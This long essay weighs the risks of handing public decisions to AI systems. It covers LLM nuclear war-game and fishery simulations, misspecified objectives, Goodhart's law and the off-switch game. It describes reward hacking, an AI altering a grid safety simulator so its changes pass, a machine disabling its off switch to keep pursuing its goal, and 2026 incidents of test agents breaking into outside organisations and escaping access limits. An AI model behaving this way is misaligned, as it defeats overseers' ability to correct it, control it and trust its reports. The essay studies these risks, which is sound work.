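A questionnaire is useful only if the answers stay the same when nothing important has changed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites other researchers' findings that language models' answers to opinion surveys change with the wording and become closer to random when the options are shuffled. It also describes a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Mazeika's team allowed for order by asking each question with the options in both orders, but this method counts a model that always picks the first option as indifferent between the two, when it may have no view at all.

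Jensen and colleagues tested eight models, most of them from late 2025 or 2026, on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varying the country and the framing. They asked every version five times and shuffled the options each time. In the military crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the prompts.

That is less serious than it sounds, because the researchers had left the models on a setting that allows some randomness. A model that gives its most common answer 85 per cent of the time will give it five times in a row only 44 per cent of the time. But for a third of the prompts, no answer came up more than three times out of five. A president who asked only once about one of those crises could get advice that the same model would have contradicted a minute later.

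### Five fishermen on a lake

Researchers can also watch what models do instead of asking what they prefer. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues did this in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), in which language models play five fishermen who share a lake. Each month the fishermen decide separately how much to catch, then see one another's catches and can discuss them. The fish left in the lake double each month, up to a limit of 100 tons. The researchers instruct each fisherman to earn as much as he can in the long run.

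If the five fishermen catch 50 tons a month between them, the fish recover each time, and the total catch over a year is at least 600 tons. If they catch all the fish in the first month, they get 100 tons and nothing more. Yet each fisherman faces the same temptation as the skippers in the ten-boat fishery, because catching an extra ton leaves him 0.6 tons ahead.

Most of the models available at the time emptied the lake. In a follow-up, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and all the Llama models, among others, typically took more than 70 per cent of the fish in the first month and had none left within a month or two. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 took less than half in the first month and kept the lake going for all 12 months. The researchers also asked each fisherman to consider what would happen if everyone fished as he did. This made no difference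 to the older Llama-2 models or to a small Qwen model, which might not have been able to carry out the reasoning.

Here the more capable models behaved better, as the case for delegation implies they would. But they had been told to maximise long-run income, which required saving the fish. A capable model told to make as much money as possible in one month would have had every reason to empty the lake. All five fishermen in these runs were also copies of one model, so each was likely to reason as the others did. Governments that relied on rival companies' machines would not have that advantage.

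### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Fuller wanted a computer to settle disputes between nuclear powers because he thought it would be neutral and calm. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

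In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield, and in 16 at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. When one side made a nuclear move, the other backed off only a quarter of the time. The players sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never used any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

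Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. When the American military first tried replacing human players with computers, its war games likewise became more "rational" but involved more nuclear use. In a nuclear crisis, fear may be one of the few things that make both sides stop, though Arkin may be right that robots without fear would shoot fewer civilians.

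GPT-5.2 seemed to be the exception only in games without a deadline. In those games it never went beyond a first use of battlefield nuclear weapons, and it lost every game against the other two models. Anyone who had tested it only in such games would have thought it safe. With a deadline, when holding back meant certain defeat, it escalated nearly to the top of the scale and won three-quarters of its games.

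The rules of the game explain some of this. Whichever side escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright, so a player that held back usually lost. The program also replaced some moves at random with more violent ones, to represent accidents. All-out nuclear war broke out three times, twice because the program replaced a less violent move that GPT-5.2 had chosen. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's totals count both accidents as the model's actions.

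No humans played Payne's game, so it cannot show that the models were more warlike than people. In an earlier simulated crisis between the United States and China, which Payne describes, language models were more aggressive than national-security experts. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study war games, argue that we can learn about models from games between them, but very little about how human leaders would fight. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they suspect that the models escalate because of the texts they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while officials express their doubts in private.

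The models tested by Jensen and colleagues look more cautious, but they faced only a single decision. They chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose actual use most often, at 1.9 per cent. A crisis involves many decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players deciding each turn. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike, nearly half of such games would include one.

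The models also weren't neutral in the way Fuller wanted. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. As Jensen's team acknowledges, this may be a fair guess at what suits a weak and isolated state, but the United States and South Korea would have little reason to defer to a machine that made that guess.

No simulation can show what a model would do in a real crisis. Nobody dies in these games, and a model may treat the leader it plays as a character in a thriller. The designer also decides which options exist and may leave out ones the model would have chosen, such as calling the other side or waiting until morning. But the results do show that a calm machine can still start a simulated nuclear war, so calm alone does not make it safe.

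### When machines behave better than people

In other experiments, language models have been kinder than people. In 2024, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had ChatGPT play standard economic games, such as dividing money with a stranger, and compared its choices with those of tens of thousands of people. Where ChatGPT differed from the typical person, it tended to be more generous and cooperative. This result is less impressive because ChatGPT has no use for money. Still, a person at a benefits office might prefer an official who is generous for no reason to one who is mean.

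Delegation can also improve how people behave, as it did in two experiments that Köbis and colleagues cite. In one, people who programmed a machine in advance to act for them cooperated more than people who made each choice themselves. In the other, groups had to contribute enough money to avert a shared disaster, and their members cooperated more when they delegated their contributions to artificial agents.

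These findings are compatible with the die game. A person who programs a machine in advance is some distance from the temptation and may think more about what would be good for everyone, while turning a dial towards profit distances a person from the blame. A government could try to get the first effect without the second by making officials write explicit rules in public before they know who will gain. In the die game, most of the people who had to write out a rule for each number stayed honest. But explicit rules cover only what the officials foresaw, and someone would still have to decide what to do about the steelworks and the flooded village.

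## What happens when the machine's objective leaves out human welfare

When the best learning programs could only play draughts, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener was already worried about what people forget to tell machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a bottle factory whose program calls for maximum production. The program follows the owner's instructions exactly, but by the time he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier, the unsold bottles may have bankrupted him.

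Wiener writes that if people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He thought more skillful machines made the problem worse. A draughts program could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice, and a fast machine might finish a task long before anyone understood how it was doing it. He expected armies to train machines on war games, and feared that such a machine might win on points while destroying the country. The language models in Payne's nuclear games played under similar rules, because the side that escalated further gained territory.

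In a 1964 passage quoted by The Marginalian (2019), Wiener asked what would happen when people have to leave a decision to a machine and "must ask the right questions in advance". Five years later, Fuller proposed that politicians yield to a computer.

Stuart Russell gives a bigger example in *Human Compatible* (2019). According to NZ Herald, people ask a machine to stop the oceans from turning acidic, and its solution uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, asphyxiating everyone. Few people asking for help with the oceans would think to mention oxygen. Losing a quarter of it would not actually asphyxiate everyone. People at sea level would get about as much oxygen as people in Bogotá get now, though many towns in the high Andes might become uninhabitable. But a machine whose objective set no limit on oxygen use might use half, leaving less oxygen in the air at sea level than any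 town on Earth has now.

### Fewer people, or people who do less

A machine meant to protect the planet might naturally be given the objective of minimising the harm that humans do. Suppose a million people each cause 10 units of harm a year. The machine could halve the total by giving them clean power and better public transport, or by halving the number of people. Both plans score the same under this objective, but only cutting the population can bring the harm down to zero.

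The machine could meet its objective without killing anyone. It could discourage people from having children, or confine them to their homes, where they would burn less fuel. If its designers ruled out shrinking the population, it could still impose a curfew, and if they ruled out curfews too, it could put a sedative in the water. The designers can block only the plans they think of, and the machine could still carry out any they missed.

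Any recent language model could explain that nobody means this by "minimise harm". The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly objects that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that the program may well understand this, but that it has no reason to avoid those problems if its objective leaves them out. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis likewise implies that a machine could understand what people want without acting on it.

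Brooks's objection makes the crudest version of the danger less likely. A machine that tries to do what people mean will not sedate them because of a badly worded request. But its developers have to train it to do that, using scores that can leave things out just as a request can.

### Forty-eight units

Pursuing an incomplete objective can do good for years and then great harm, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a country has 48 units of land and labour to divide between emission cuts (*a*), wildlife habitat (*b*) and food (*c*). People's welfare is ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*. With logarithms, a unit matters more when there is less of something, so going from two units of food to one lowers welfare as much as going from 30 to 15.

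The government puts a machine in charge and tells it to maximise ln *a* + ln *b*. Nobody mentions food because there is plenty of it.

| Emission cuts | Habitat | Food | Machine's score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 30 | 4.39 | 7.80 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | 5.55 | 8.32 |
| 21.3 | 21.3 | 5.4 | 6.12 | 7.80 |
| 23.5 | 23.5 | 1 | 6.31 | 6.31 |

At first, the machine raises welfare, because people started with more food than they needed and too little of the other two goods. Welfare peaks when there are 16 units of each good. After that, the machine's score keeps rising while welfare falls, and by the time food is down to 5.4 units, welfare is back at its starting level. Cutting food further, from 1 unit to 0.01, would raise the score by only 0.04 but reduce welfare from 6.31 to 1.75.

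If the machine moves one unit a year out of food, people's welfare rises for 14 years and then falls, but stays above its starting level until year 25. It falls more in the next four years than in the previous 11.

In year 14, the government's excellent record would show that the machine is competent, but it would give no evidence about whether the machine's objective includes food. A machine whose objective correctly included food would have made exactly the same changes in those 14 years. The two machines would differ only in year 15, when the one with the correct objective would stop making changes.

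The danger also grows with the machine's skill. Even with the wrong objective, a machine that never managed to move more than 14 units would do only good. A slightly more skilled one would do some harm, and one that could overcome every obstacle would starve the country.

### When an omission has to do harm

This example could be a fluke of the numbers, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a much more general result. They imagine a world with *L* features that people care about, and a machine whose objective includes fewer than *L* of them. The machine keeps changing the world so that its score approaches the highest possible value. Whichever features the designers included, this eventually pushes people's welfare below any level one cares to name, provided that four conditions hold:

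- People always prefer more of each feature to less.
- Resources are limited, so the machine cannot keep increasing one feature without reducing another.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. In mathematical terms, for every level of welfare *u*, the set of possible states with welfare of at least *u* is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
- At least one omitted feature can fall low enough.

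Diminishing returns, like those in the budget, are usually enough to meet the third condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a website that chooses what to show its users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being, but they build only the first two into its objective because the others are harder to measure. In the calculation, total welfare rises, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same happens whichever two of the four features they include.

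The fourth condition matters in practice. If a law guaranteed at least 10 units of food, the machine in the budget example would stop at 19, 19 and 10, where welfare is 8.19. People would be better off than at the start, even though the machine's objective did not include food. Many narrow machines have a floor of this kind. A program that controls a building's cooling may leave some offices too warm, but it cannot take away the tenants' food, as a machine in charge of a country's farmland could.

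The theorem also doesn't specify how long "eventually" is, and it assumes a machine that can raise its score as high as the world allows, so it doesn't show that a particular machine in 2026 will do serious harm. But it shows that a slightly better set of features that still leaves some out would not make a powerful enough machine safe.

### Measures that become targets

Economists call part of this problem Goodhart's law. In 1975, Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when officials use them to control the economy. People now usually state the law more broadly, as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

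The researchers David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant have distinguished four ways this can happen. A fisheries ministry could fall into all of them:

- It picks the best of 100 fishing grounds by a single count. The highest count is probably high partly by luck, so the ground has fewer fish than it seems.
- It takes large catches as a sign of plentiful fish. This works until the boats are catching the last of them.
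- It notices that healthy fisheries have busy harbours, and builds a bigger harbour.
- It announces how it will count the fish, and the skippers guide the survey ship to the best shoal.

A more capable machine could make the first two problems worse. If it picked the best of a million plans instead of the best of 100, there would be more chances for a plan to win through luck or error, and the winning plan might be far outside anything people had tried.

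Some measures remain useful after they become targets, so Goodhart's law is too strong if it means that none do. A country that tries to reduce its count of road deaths usually has to save lives to do so, because road deaths are hard to hide. The law is most serious when the measure is easier to improve than the thing it stands for.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a company that lets an AI maintain the software for an electricity grid, and rewards it for keeping outages low and passing regular safety simulations. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down when a sensor reading looks dangerous. The AI therefore loosens the limits that trigger these shutdowns, then alters the simulator so the software still passes. An AI that acted at random would do little damage, because it would struggle to get even one change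 accepted.

Suppose the looser limits cut outages from 100 a year to 20 but add a 5 per cent chance each year that the whole grid will collapse. The company would have a 60 per cent chance of going ten years with fewer outages and no collapse. After that, its managers might well let the AI run a second grid.

### Why a machine might resist being switched off

In the budget example, people could presumably stop the machine when food ran short. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that any sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective would try to prevent this, since it could not achieve the objective if someone switched it off. By the same reasoning, it would have reason to acquire money, energy and computers, which are useful for almost any goal.

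Suppose a machine is built to remove 100 units of carbon from the air each year for ten years, and there is a one-in-five chance that a new government will switch it off after the first year. Its expected total is 820 units. If it disables the switch, it will remove 1,000. If its objective counts only the carbon removed, it has a reason to disable the switch and no reason to leave it alone, even though its designers never told it to protect itself.

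The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks such scenarios project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, said that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. They are right that a machine need not feel fear or ambition, but Russell's argument requires neither, since the carbon machine disables the switch to raise its result from 820 to 1,000.

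The argument needs other assumptions that critics can reasonably question. If there were an even chance that engineers would catch the machine tampering and shut it down at once, it could expect to remove only 500 units by trying, so it would do better to leave the switch alone. The machine must also care about results over a long period and have many possible actions. A program that picks chiller settings every five minutes has no use for a second power station and couldn't get one by changing those settings. The argument also assumes a single fixed objective, which a language model trained partly to imitate people may not have.

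These limits make the argument weak for most of today's narrow machines. They are less reassuring about the machine Fuller wanted, which would manage the world's resources for decades and have power over nearly everything. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, says fixed objectives make a loss of control "almost inevitable" once machines are capable enough. The argument doesn't support a claim that strong, because whether a machine gains by resisting control depends on what it can do and who is watching.

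Pinker also argues that advanced societies have a culture of safety that will deal with serious risks from AI. Russell cites Chernobyl and Fukushima as counterexamples, and adds that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out what could go wrong. Road safety partly supports Pinker's argument, but engineers learned much of what they know about it from crashes. They could not learn this way from a machine that got out of control the first time it failed.

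### Passing the test

Researchers have good evidence that AI systems pursue high scores in ways their developers did not intend, a behaviour called reward hacking. The evidence comes mostly from programming, where developers often train a model by rewarding it when its code passes a set of tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies how reward hacking emerges and spreads, cites the June 2025 report "Recent frontier models are reward hacking" by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

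In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models new programming problems in a setting where they could not access the answers. Nearly every model looked for the answers anyway instead of working them out, mostly on the hardest problems. Some models searched much more often and more persistently than others.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests in simple artificial worlds, where a model could see its reward but not a second score for safety. Leading models earned high rewards and did worse on safety, although nobody had trained them for these tasks. Some models that behaved safely may have misunderstood the task. The problem also affects ordinary conversation. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so some chat models have learned from those ratings to flatter their users.

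The two papers disagree about what causes the behaviour. Gui thinks the models learned a shortcut from training problems whose answers they could find, and does not take it as a sign of intelligence. If so, developers could prevent much of it by keeping the answers out of the models' reach. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* concludes that the behaviour follows from using capable models to optimise any proxy, however they are trained. Both could be partly right. A model may carry a habit from training into problems where it is useless, as Gui's results suggest, and a more capable model may still find loopholes that its developers missed.

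Nobody was harmed in these tests, and a model that searches for an answer is far less serious than one that starves a country. But the tests undermine the use of trial scores to decide when a machine is ready for more power. If a government plans to hand over farmland to any machine that scores well enough, it needs trials that a machine can pass only by farming well.

### Putting food back in

The simplest remedy is to add what the designers left out. If the machine in the budget example maximises ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*, it stops at 16 units of each. The weight on food doesn't have to be exact. At half the correct weight, the machine leaves 9.6 units of food and welfare is 8.17, still higher than at the start. At a tenth of the correct weight, though, it leaves 2.3 units and welfare falls to 7.09.

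This fix works for any omission people have noticed. It doesn't protect clean water, medicine or free time if nobody has thought to list them, and a machine that can no longer take resources from food may take them from one of these instead. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can fix any single failure once they know about it, but worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

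A second remedy is for the machine to learn what people want. Russell's proposed machine would have the sole objective of satisfying human preferences, but would start out unsure what they are. According to Preposterous Universe's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, it would infer them from people's behavior, so nobody would have to write a complete list. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell adds that such a machine needs no separate instruction to preserve itself, unlike the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories.

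Uncertainty about what people value is not enough to make the machine safe. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that people care about food as much as habitat. If it averages over its uncertainty and goes ahead, it will give food a tenth of the correct weight and leave 2.3 units. But it could do much better by asking first, so it has a good reason to check with people before making a large change. This is an advantage over a machine that is certain of the wrong objective.

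Watching people is an unreliable way to learn what they want, especially if people decide as badly as the case for machine control assumes. A machine that watched the ten skippers overfish might infer that they did not care about next year's fish, when each of them cared but could not protect the stock alone. To avoid such errors, the machine would have to distinguish choices that show what people want from mistakes and from choices people felt forced to make. Somebody would have to teach it to do that or check its conclusions.

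Marklund and colleagues argue that an objective learned from data is just as dangerous as a written one if the machine treats it as fixed. Under their assumptions, a safe objective would have to contain at least *D*/*p* bits of information about people's wishes. Here *p* is the highest chance, for any single outcome, that a capable machine could bring it about, and *D* grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. When *p* is tiny, designers need a long list of alternatives, because most of the safe outcomes they describe will turn out to be impossible. For the electricity grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

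This calculation probably makes the task look harder than it is. Its basic form assumes that a machine can infer nothing about one outcome from knowing how good another is. In reality, a machine that has learned that people hate a blackout in Lyon can guess how they would feel about one in Marseille. The researchers also consider a version in which outcomes fall into groups and the machine generalises perfectly within each group. They think it would still need an enormous amount of information, but they still assume that it can infer nothing about one group from another. How far machines can generalise about human values is an open question, and the answer largely determines how worrying the result is.

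Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people should keep revising the objective. Leaving food out of the budget was right at first, because with 9 units of habitat and 30 of food, moving one unit from food to habitat gains about three times as much welfare as it loses. The omission became a mistake only after year 14. If people regularly reviewed which things mattered most to them and updated the objective, the machine could go on improving their lives. This works in the model as long as the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with the pace of the reviews, and does not stop people from changing its objective.

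### Limiting how hard the machine tries

The remaining remedy is to keep the imperfect objective but limit how far the machine can pursue it. In the budget, stopping the machine after it has moved between 1 and 24 units leaves people better off than at the start. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version that they call Goldilocks' law. It says that however little designers can tell a machine about what people want, in most circumstances some combination of an objective and a limit on the machine's efforts gives better results than having no machine.

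AI companies already use such limits. They may penalise a model for drifting too far from how it behaved before the last stage of training, or end the training early. The cooling program that Luo and colleagues tested also had to keep within dozens of limits on its settings and results.

Goldilocks' law shows that a good limit exists, but not how to find it. The government could know that the machine should stop after 14 units only if it knew how much people value food, and in that case it could have included food in the objective. A cautious government could set a low limit and raise it slowly, which would be safer but would give up much of the benefit.

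Another option is to forbid the machine from changing anything its objective leaves out. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every gain in the machine's score is then a real gain for people. But in the budget example, a machine that could not touch the 30 units of food would have only 18 units to divide between emission cuts and habitat. These already have 9 each, so the machine could do no good. It would also have to identify what it must not change, which is difficult when the problem began with things nobody had listed.

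All these limits reduce the advantage machines are supposed to have over people. A cautious program can still save a tenth of the energy used to cool a building. But someone who wants machines to take over because people have been too timid about the climate will find it harder to accept a machine that makes only small changes.

### Bad targets without machines

A defender of machine control can point out that people also pursue bad proxies. The government behind Robodebt, for example, treated every false debt as progress towards its savings target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that small changes in people's incentives often produce surprising and harmful behaviour, and that no contract can cover every situation.

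The Soviet whaling industry was much like Wiener's bottle factory, though no computer was involved. Its fleets had to meet output targets in the national plan. Between 1948 and 1973 they killed about 180,000 more whales than the government reported, although the country had little use for much of the catch.

One difference between people and machines is that people working towards a bad target also have other aims. Some Soviet biologists secretly kept the true catch records, and scientists published them after the Soviet Union fell. An official told to maximise emission cuts and habitat would notice a bread shortage because he needs bread too. If he kept following his instructions, his neighbours would object. A machine that needs only electricity could miss the shortage.

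Institutions are also slow and often fail to achieve their aims, which limits the harm they do when those aims are bad. Officials checking cases by hand could never have issued as many false debts as Australia's automated Robodebt scheme did.

Machines also have some advantages over people. A machine's written objective can be easier to read than a minister's motives, and its designers can test it in a simulation first, as Silvestro's team did with the conservation program CAPTAIN. Designers can also correct a machine's objective overnight, whereas a ministry may defend a bad target for a decade because careers depend on it. But designers can make that correction only if they notice the mistake in time and still control the machine.

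## Whether handed-over decisions can be limited and taken back

A middle position between refusing all delegation and giving machines control of the planet is to hand over only decisions whose results people can check and undo. A machine might set this month's catch limit, because the ministry can count the fish and change the limit next month, but it should not decide whether to dam the river where the fish breed. The God Machine would also fail this test, because the elected assembly that reviews it could never change its permanent lists.

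Suppose people's decisions cause 100 units of harm a year. A machine would cut this to 60, but each year it has a chance *p* of a serious failure that adds *C* units of harm. Its expected harm is 60 + *pC*, so delegation reduces expected harm only when *p* is below 40/*C*. If the failure is irreversible and adds 10,000 units, *p* has to be below 0.4 per cent. If people can catch the failure and repair the damage, so that it adds only 200 units, *p* can be anything below 20 per cent.

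Improving the machine's everyday decisions makes much less difference:

| Yearly harm with the machine | Highest *p* if the failure is irreversible | Highest *p* if people can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 40% |
| 0 | 1% | 50% |

A machine that did no everyday harm would still not be worth using if it had a 2 per cent chance of an irreversible failure. The mediocre machine in the first row could fail nearly one year in five and still be worth using if people could repair the damage.

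Reversibility also makes it possible to test the machine. To be 95 per cent confident that *p*, the annual chance of failure, is below 0.4 per cent, a ministry would need about 750 years without a failure. To be equally confident that it is below 20 per cent, the ministry would need 14 years. It could learn faster by running many machines at once, but copies of the same software might all fail in the same year for the same reason. The calculation also assumes that the chance of failure stays constant, but a machine with an incomplete objective may do no harm until something the objective omits runs short.

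People will also miss some failures. If they catch nine in ten, the average loss per failure is 1,180, and *p* has to be below 3.4 per cent. If they catch only half, the limit falls to 0.8 per cent, almost as low as if they caught none. Correcting a failure also may not undo all the harm. By the time the Australian government cancelled the false Robodebt debts, people had already spent months worrying about them.

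### What waiting costs

People also make irreversible mistakes, often by waiting. Biologists had warned for years that the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a tiny Australian bat, was dying out. In July 2009, the government approved an attempt to breed it in captivity. The team sent to catch the bats found only one and failed to catch it, and nobody has detected the species since that August.

A fair comparison has to include such losses under human management, such as how often ministries destroy a fishery, as well as the risk that the machine would destroy one. If human management has a 1 per cent yearly chance of an irreversible loss of 10,000, and the machine would replace that risk with its own, then *p* can be as high as 1.4 per cent.

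However, the bat needed the government to act sooner on advice it already had, which did not require giving a machine power over the government. People's failures also tend to be less likely to happen all at once. If ten ministries each have an independent 1 per cent chance of losing their fishery in a given year, they will almost never lose all ten together. A single machine running all ten might have the same expected losses but a 1 per cent chance of losing them all at once, and a region that has lost one fishery can still eat fish from the other nine.

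### A machine with a reason to wait

An off switch is useful only if the machine leaves it alone. A machine that counts nothing but the carbon it removes may do better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, show how a different objective could change this. Their machine, called a robot in the paper, aims to do what is best for a person, but is unsure what that is. It has thought of an action and has three options:

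- It can act at once, which prevents her from stopping it.
- It can propose the action and wait while she decides whether to let it go ahead or switch the machine off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the machine must decide whether to close a bay to fishing boats. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the closure is worth +10 to the minister and a 40 per cent chance of −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it waits for the minister's decision, and she knows what she wants, she will approve a good closure and block a bad one, so the expected value is 6. The machine therefore has a reason to wait, because her decision would give it information it lacks.

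In general, the machine's incentive to wait is Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0), where *U* is what the action is worth to the person, π(*U*) is the chance that she lets it go ahead, and E is the average over the machine's beliefs. For the bay, Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. If the person never makes a mistake, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good for her and some to it being bad.

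The result can fail when the minister makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the closure is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting at once as long as *e* is below 40 per cent. But if the machine is 99 per cent sure that the closure is good, waiting is worth 9.9 − 10*e* and acting is worth 9.8, so it will wait only if she errs less than 1 per cent of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the machine defers only to someone who is less likely to be wrong than it is.

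Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to let the child switch the car off. This is a problem for the case for machine control, which assumes that people decide worse than machines would. A machine that operated on this assumption might similarly not let a government minister switch it off. It might be right, but a machine that overestimated its own judgement would do the same, and the minister could not easily tell which machine was right.

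Later work has relaxed the original assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person communicates her preferences and the machine estimates them. If she is not fully rational, the machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty is not enough. The machine that was 99 per cent sure about the bay was still uncertain, and would have ignored a minister who erred one time in 20.

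Designers can't solve this by making the machine as unsure as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem gets worse when the machine has more actions to choose from, as a machine running an economy would. They also assumed that the machine can learn what the person wants only from her decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

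The game does not cover machines with other objectives. The minister's wish to stop the carbon machine would give it no information relevant to its objective. Developers of language models train them to accept correction, rather than writing in an objective like the one in the game, and put barriers around them in case the training fails.

### When the barriers failed

AI agents got past such barriers several times in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

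People took longer to notice the attack than to respond to it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed it before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted its outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post of 31 August. In September, another OpenAI agent got round a restriction on its internet access, and the company announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved the public release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported.

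These failures were much closer to the 200 in the calculation than to the 10,000, because the developers could still stop their systems and chose to. But most of the affected work was testing and training, which a company can suspend without interrupting an essential service. A city that relied on an agent to run its water supply would find a two-week pause much harder.

### Officials who see only what the machine shows them

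Governments that use algorithms often promise that a person will oversee them. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that most of the evidence suggests people cannot do this reliably. He adds that requiring oversight can make things worse by giving officials a false sense of security about adopting an algorithm, and by making it easier for the vendor and the policymakers to escape blame when it does harm.

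More recent experiments support part of this. In 2023, the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists assessed about 80 per cent of the images correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced group got about 20 per cent right, and even the most experienced got only about 46 per cent.

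People can also trust a machine too little, as most of the judges who overruled the bail formula did. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either when the people alone were better than the AI, so human checks seem to help most where there is least reason to delegate.

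This is a serious problem for the middle position, but it does not make oversight useless. Some failures are easier to catch than a tumour on a scan, and a ministry can measure how well its officials catch them. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to test whether screeners notice them. A fisheries ministry could slip 50 ruinous catch limits into the orders its officials review. If they caught 45, the ministry could estimate that they catch roughly nine in ten, the rate the calculation needs. If they caught five, it would know that ten years without a veto was little evidence that the orders were sound.

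Green wants agencies to present evidence that their planned oversight works, and then get the public's approval, before they adopt an algorithm. This would slow governments down, and the delay would sometimes do harm. But if an agency cannot show that its officials would notice a bad decision, it has little basis for calling that decision reversible.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its recommendations, and stop it. The Act also says that overseers should be made aware of people's tendency to rely too much on a machine. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

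These duties do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including policing and decisions about public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. The Act does not set the share of a machine's errors that overseers must catch, and the example of the radiologists suggests that a trained person with full authority to overrule a machine may still miss most of them.

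The list also has gaps. It includes systems that decide whether to reclaim welfare payments, but the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only follow rules written by people. The Act might therefore not cover a program that only divided a year's income by 26.

### Albania's minister for tenders

Albania, which hopes to join the EU by 2030, seemed to go much further than any member state in handing decisions to a machine. In September 2025, its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an avatar called Diella as the minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. He promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible", according to *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026). Firstpost reported that the power to award contracts would pass from the ministries to Diella step by step.

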